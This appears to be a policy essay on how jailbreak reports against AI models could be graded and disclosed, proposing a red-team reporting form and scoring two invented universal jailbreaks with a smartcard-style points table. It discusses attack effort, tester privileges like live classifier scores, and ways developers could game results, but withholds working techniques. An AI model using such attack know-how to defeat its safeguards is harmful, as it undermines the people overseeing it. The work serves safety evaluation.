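Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Both have a professional interest in better treatment for outside testers, but the confidentiality terms they quote come from the companies themselves. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

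Government institutes are the closest match to a certification body, which for smartcards can already be a public agency such as Germany's BSI. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity. The agencies would consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in long automated tasks, how dangerous the output is and how many people could obtain the technique. These agencies don't depend on developers' fees, and they can examine output that is too dangerous to publish.

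Their independence from the rest of government is less certain. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so in that dispute it would have been judging its own department's case. A British or international institute would avoid this conflict, but AISI relies on voluntary access, and Anthropic left it out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. The National Security Agency's slow evaluations also suggest that a government body with too few specialists could delay every release.

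An industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum would have the specialists. It has already arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. But industries tend to write tests that their products can pass. Anderson and Fuloria describe US standards for high-security locks that required resistance to picking but not to "bumping", a simple technique that opened most of the locks on the market. The smartcard group included laboratories and certification bodies as well as manufacturers. A similarly mixed group could maintain a points table and a collection of scored examples for AI, but companies shouldn't have the final say on ratings of their own or their competitors' models.

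Accredited private evaluators could handle far more cases than a government institute and would compete for skilled staff. They would face the same pressure as certification laboratories, and probably more, because there are only a few leading AI developers and losing one as a client could ruin a small firm. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers perhaps shouldn't be free to choose the laboratory when other people have to rely on the result. A scheme for AI could assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. It would still need someone above the evaluators to settle disputes, as the PIN terminal case showed.

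Companies could also do without a judge by publishing their criteria and evidence and letting outsiders criticise the ratings. This would avoid certification, which can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel, while developers change their safeguards within weeks. Public criticism works well if anyone can repeat the test, but not if the evidence is a working jailbreak for biological weapons, which only a few people should see.

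AI Frontiers proposes a compromise in which developers would publish their grading criteria now and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include those decisions. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive and grade reports, alert every affected developer and agree on a disclosure date. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

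CERT/CC's success is stronger evidence that a clearinghouse can coordinate than that it can grade severity. A software company can acknowledge and fix a flaw without accepting a severity score, but a rating that could take a model off the market would meet much more resistance. The clearinghouse would need a public body behind it to decide disputed cases, industry specialists to maintain the scored examples, and testers whom the developer hadn't chosen. It would also have to work much faster than a smartcard scheme, because even a sound rating would have been useless in the Fable 5 dispute if it had taken a month.

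## A reporting form, worked through on one test

Whoever settles disputes about jailbreaks will need reports that give the same facts in the same form. Developers already publish a lot about their safety tests, and a growing body of rules and guidance covers what they should publish. Most of it is about what a model can do, and much less is about how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

### Existing rules and guidance

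The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) has written a template for a company's safety policy, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter and partly on SB 53, a Californian transparency law, but cautions that the template may not fully comply with these rules. The August version (METR, 2025) includes independent outside assessments of models, deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a policy review at least once a year. Provisions like these determine who tests a model and how often, but two outside assessors could satisfy them and still describe an attacker's effort in different units.

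McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a much more detailed standard for the written report. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and produced a checklist and a three-page template. STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemical and biological misuse. It doesn't cover red teaming, but many of its items have an obvious equivalent there.

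| STREAM checklist item | Equivalent for a red-team report |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the safeguards active during the test | The same, with the date |
| Number of questions and method of scoring | Number of harmful requests and the threshold for success |
| Agreement between graders | Agreement on whether an answer is harmful |
| Average or best performance, uncertainty and number of runs | Success rate and number of attempts |
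| Who the human comparison group were and how the testers recruited them | Who the attackers were and what they could do |
| Results that would disprove the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them beforehand | A success criterion fixed before testing |
| Notable disagreements about the results | The developer's objections to the testers' findings |

The STREAM checklist has no items for how long an attack takes, what inside knowledge it requires or what it costs, because a benchmark has no attacker. A red-team form has to add them. STREAM also covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the checklist, partly to learn which items developers would find hard to supply. A red-team form would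 need a similar trial before any regulator made it compulsory.

Industry guidance has only gradually come to cover safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explicitly leaves out methods for testing them. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes how member companies build and assess safeguards, and their known limitations. In a later report on cyberattack, the Forum recommends red-teamers who have both attacking skill and specialised knowledge of the subject. It also recommends testing a system as users will receive it, which rules out privileges such as live classifier scores. The report calls standardised methods for testing safeguards under attack a critical need for the industry.

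Part of the form should be filled in before testing starts. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should adopt the procedures of teams that test ordinary computer systems, including formal rules of engagement and a realistic model of the attacker. In a literature review they cite, none of the papers on AI red teams reported such a planning stage. This omission is serious because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly.

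### How results from 2026 compare

Published results from 2026 differ in most of these respects, even among AISI's tests of cyberattacks. The table compares three AISI tests with three others. One of the others comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers. In its tests, an answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

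| Test | What counted as success | Effort reported | Limit on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Fable 5 | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks | A few hours, then about two days | Unclear whether AISI saw classifier scores or was exempt from bans |
| AISI on GPT-5.5 | A jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied | Six hours | OpenAI later updated the safeguards |
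| AISI on GPT-5.6 | Universal cyber jailbreaks | Hours, in some cases | OpenAI acted against these particular attacks before release |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | Detailed answers to eight target queries | Development time | Red-teamers report their own times |
| FAR.AI's automated search | Success on at least three-quarters of 72 requests in a domain | Fees for using the model | Leaves out wages and the cost of the tools |
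| Public tracker of 54 models | One break | Chance of a break in one attempt | An attempt has no fixed length |

A reader can't rank Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from the first three rows, although the same institute tested all three. The last two rows do allow rankings, because the testers ran the same test on every model. Gray Swan, which runs the tracker, takes its attacks from public competitions.

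Identical tests can't replace open-ended testing by experts, for which a common form is the only option. The tests also change over time. Timm and colleagues plan to add each major new model to FAR.AI's leaderboard and to revise their minimum standard as attacks and defences improve, so a report that cites the leaderboard or the standard needs to give the version.

### Two invented jailbreaks on the smartcard table

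Nobody appears to have published a proposal to score jailbreaks with the Common Criteria points table. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) classifies attacks on neural networks by criteria that include their scope and the knowledge they need. The closest recent proposals are Anthropic's draft severity scale and the Frontier Model Forum's system, which Ferreira reports. Both combine some measure of effort with measures of harm.

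The two results here are invented. In result A, one expert finds a universal jailbreak in six hours with public information and an ordinary computer. In result B, experts in two fields need more than a month to find one. They have specialised equipment, a document that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and live classifier scores, which the developer gives to only a few testers under strict contracts. An attacker without those scores would need an estimated four months or more. In both cases, a layman can repeat the jailbreak in less than an hour once it has been found.

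| Factor | A | B with privileges | B without privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | | | |
| Elapsed time | Under a day: 1 | Over a month: 5 | Over four months: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Multiple experts: 7 | Multiple experts: 7 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 |
| Access | Under 10 accounts: 0 | Under 10 accounts: 0 | Under 10 accounts: 0 |
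| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Privileges, scored as open samples | None: 0 | Sensitive: 5 | None: 0 |
| *Sum* | *7* | *22* | *18* |
| **Exploitation** | | | |
| Elapsed time | Under an hour: 0 | Under an hour: 0 | Under an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Layman: 0 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Under 10 accounts: 0 | Under 10 accounts: 0 | Under 10 accounts: 0 |
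| Equipment | Standard: 2 | Standard: 2 | Standard: 2 |
| *Sum* | *2* | *2* | *2* |
| **Total** | **9** | **24** | **20** |
| **The model resists attackers with** | No rating | Enhanced-basic potential | Basic potential |

Under ENISA's rule for open samples, the lower total counts, so B scores 20 and the model in that test resists only basic attackers. The privileges add 5 points, but the months they save are worth only 1 point, because the time scale stops at four months. A certification body would probably ask for more analysis, because the two totals are 4 points apart.

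B's total is low because repeating the jailbreak takes almost no effort. B scores only 2 points for exploitation, for the use of an ordinary computer. If each repetition took a proficient attacker several days with specialised equipment, exploitation would score 4 for time, 2 for skill and 4 for equipment, bringing the total to 28. The model would move up two bands, to moderate, even though the jailbreak was no harder to find.

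A jailbreak that a layman can copy can hardly ever reach the top band. With only public information and no privileges, identification scores at most 23 points, and only if it takes several experts over four months, more than a hundred accounts and several kinds of bespoke equipment. Repetition adds 2 points, for a total of 25, which is 6 short of a high rating.

### Result B as a profile

A profile reports the same test without adding anything up. The entries below are fictional, like the result, and leave out how the jailbreak works.

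| Field | Entry for result B |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model M, version 2.1, tested from 5 October to 20 November 2026 |
| Success criterion, fixed on 1 October | Answers at least 36 of 40 prohibited cyber requests, each at least half as well as the same model without safeguards |
| Result | One universal jailbreak, which worked on 37 of the 40 |
| Time to find | 46 days with privileges; about 138 days without them (estimate) |
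| Time to repeat | Five people followed the instructions; median 20 minutes, slowest 50 minutes |
| Skill at defeating safeguards | To find: experts in jailbreaking and in reverse engineering. To repeat: none |
| Knowledge of the subject | To find: an expert in cyberattack, who checked the answers. To repeat: none, though using the answers takes some programming |
| Inside knowledge | One document, available under a non-disclosure agreement |
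| Privileges | Live classifier scores, used throughout; no exemption from bans |
| Accounts | Six used, four of them banned; about eight needed without the privileges (estimate) |
| Spending | To find: €60,000 for a computer and €9,000 in model fees, excluding wages. To repeat: under €1 |
| AI agents | None used |
| Tester effort | Three people, 840 hours, including 240 on approaches that failed |
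| Unsuccessful lines of attack | Four published types of technique, 60 hours each; all four worked on an older model |
| Status | The developer blocked the jailbreak on 27 November |

The success criterion specifies prohibited requests because some blocked requests aren't dangerous. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that can serve both attackers and defenders, and benign uses. Fable 5's classifiers also block a large share of the low-risk group, as a safety margin. A tester who got only those requests through would beat the classifiers without getting anything Anthropic considers highly concerning.

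The estimate of 138 days needs a basis that a reviewer can check. In this example, a second team working without classifier scores took three times as long as the first over the opening stage of the attack, so the report multiplies 46 days by three. The ratio could easily be wrong. A ratio of 2.5 would reduce the estimate to 115 days, the time score from 6 to 5, and the total to 19. The band would stay the same, but readers of the profile could see the weakness in the estimate and substitute their own.

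The failed attacks are useful only if the testers carried them out properly. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* warns that researchers who attack a system with full knowledge of its design have often applied the attacks wrongly and may have reached false conclusions. In the profile, the testers guard against this by showing that each technique still works on an older model. Even so, 60 hours without success shows only that a jailbreak takes at least about 20 hours on average, at 95% confidence, which is little evidence of what a patient attacker could do with the same techniques.

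Severity belongs in a separate entry, because every field above would be the same even if Model M's answers gave attackers only what they could already get from a public tool.

### A total or a profile

A total is useful to a regulator because it can go straight into a rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores below 21. B would fail by one point, but that result depends on an estimate of eight accounts. At ten accounts, B would pass.

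The car industry's table has the same problem on a larger scale. Breier and Hou point out that its bands for high, medium and low feasibility are 14, 6 and 5 points wide. In their examples, changes in what attackers collectively know move the score by up to 16 points, and those in the assumed attacker's circumstances move it by up to 10. A regulator who saw only the total wouldn't know which assumption had determined the band.

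Rules can also refer to individual fields. A regulator could require that no layman be able to find a universal jailbreak within a week, or that a developer block any reported jailbreak within two days if a layman can repeat it in an hour. A and B would both trigger the second rule, although their totals are 9 and 20. These limits are arbitrary too, but non-specialists can understand and debate them.

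A developer that received both reports should fix A first, because another expert could find it in an afternoon. The totals give the same order, but the developer doesn't need them, since A is at least as easy as B on every factor. If someone published both sets of instructions, the two jailbreaks would be equally urgent, and only the entries for repetition would show that they were.

Researchers have the most to gain from a profile, because it keeps the original figures, which they need to study whether safeguards are improving.

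The best argument for a total is that most readers won't study fifteen entries. They will pick one number, probably the hours, and the headline will be as misleading as it would be without the form. A total at least reflects skill and equipment as well as time. Quoting the two phase scores, 18 to find and 2 to repeat, is nearly as short and preserves the most important fact about B, which is that it took much more effort to find than to repeat.

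### How developers and testers could game the form

The success criterion is the easiest entry to manipulate. B's jailbreak worked on 37 of 40 requests. If the developer had set the threshold at 38 after seeing the result, it could have truthfully reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Registering the criterion with an outside body before the test prevents this, and publishing "37 of 40" lets readers apply a different threshold.

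Scoring by points also gives the developer a reason to change how it classifies documents. Reclassifying its confidential document from restricted to sensitive would raise B's score from 20 to 22 and move the model up a band without making it any safer. ENISA makes this harder for smartcards by requiring a site audit. A profile gives the developer less to gain, because it describes who can get the document and has no pass mark.

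A testing firm may overstate its hours to look thorough or understate them to look brilliant. A form should therefore distinguish measured times from self-reported ones, such as the time red-teamers said they took to develop each jailbreak in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Effort figures also depend on what is counted. Anthropic counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, in order to leave out people who were using the programme for other purposes. This filter is reasonable, but it could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

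Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. Listing each test in a public register before it begins would show whether a developer had left out any results.

No form can stop a company from lying. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. The best protection is to keep the underlying evidence so that outsiders can check the developer's claims. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends preserving test settings, timestamps, model outputs and scoring records for authorised auditors.

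Unfiled forms may be a bigger problem than false entries. Legal scholars quoted by AI Frontiers warn that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If the form is voluntary, developers with the worst results have the most reason not to fill it in. A legal duty to report would remove that choice, and lawmakers could soften the duty by limiting how courts may use the reports. However, people harmed by a model might need that evidence.

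### What to keep from attackers

A report can help attackers by revealing part of the method or by drawing attention to a target that is easier than they thought. Removing technical details prevents only the first. If the developer published A's profile before fixing the jailbreak, capable attackers would learn that six hours of work might be enough.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* lists what to withhold from the public: exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code, procedures for transforming requests and detailed attack settings. No entry in B's profile requires any of these. The riskiest entry is the list of unsuccessful approaches, since naming them would save an attacker 240 hours. The public version can say how many there were and how long was spent on each, and a confidential version can name them.

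To make the confidential part credible, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. For B, the institute could confirm that the instructions exist, that five people followed them, and that the 40 requests were dangerous enough to justify the criterion. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but it has less reason than the developer to make the model look good.

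How much the developer should see is less obvious. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends telling developers in general terms how a safeguard failed but withholding the test prompts, so that they fix the weakness instead of blocking the known examples. That is sensible for prompts that testers will reuse. But a developer that has to block a working jailbreak today needs to see it, so testers should share the jailbreak and withhold a separate set of requests for checking the fix.

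Confidentiality agreements should protect only harmful outputs and full prompts, as AI Frontiers proposes, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. B's developer blocked the jailbreak a week after testing ended, so the testers could publish the profile with little risk. If Model M's weights were available to download, the developer couldn't fix the copies people already had, and waiting would not make publication safer. The testers would then have to weigh the public's interest in knowing against the number of attackers who hadn't yet thought to try.
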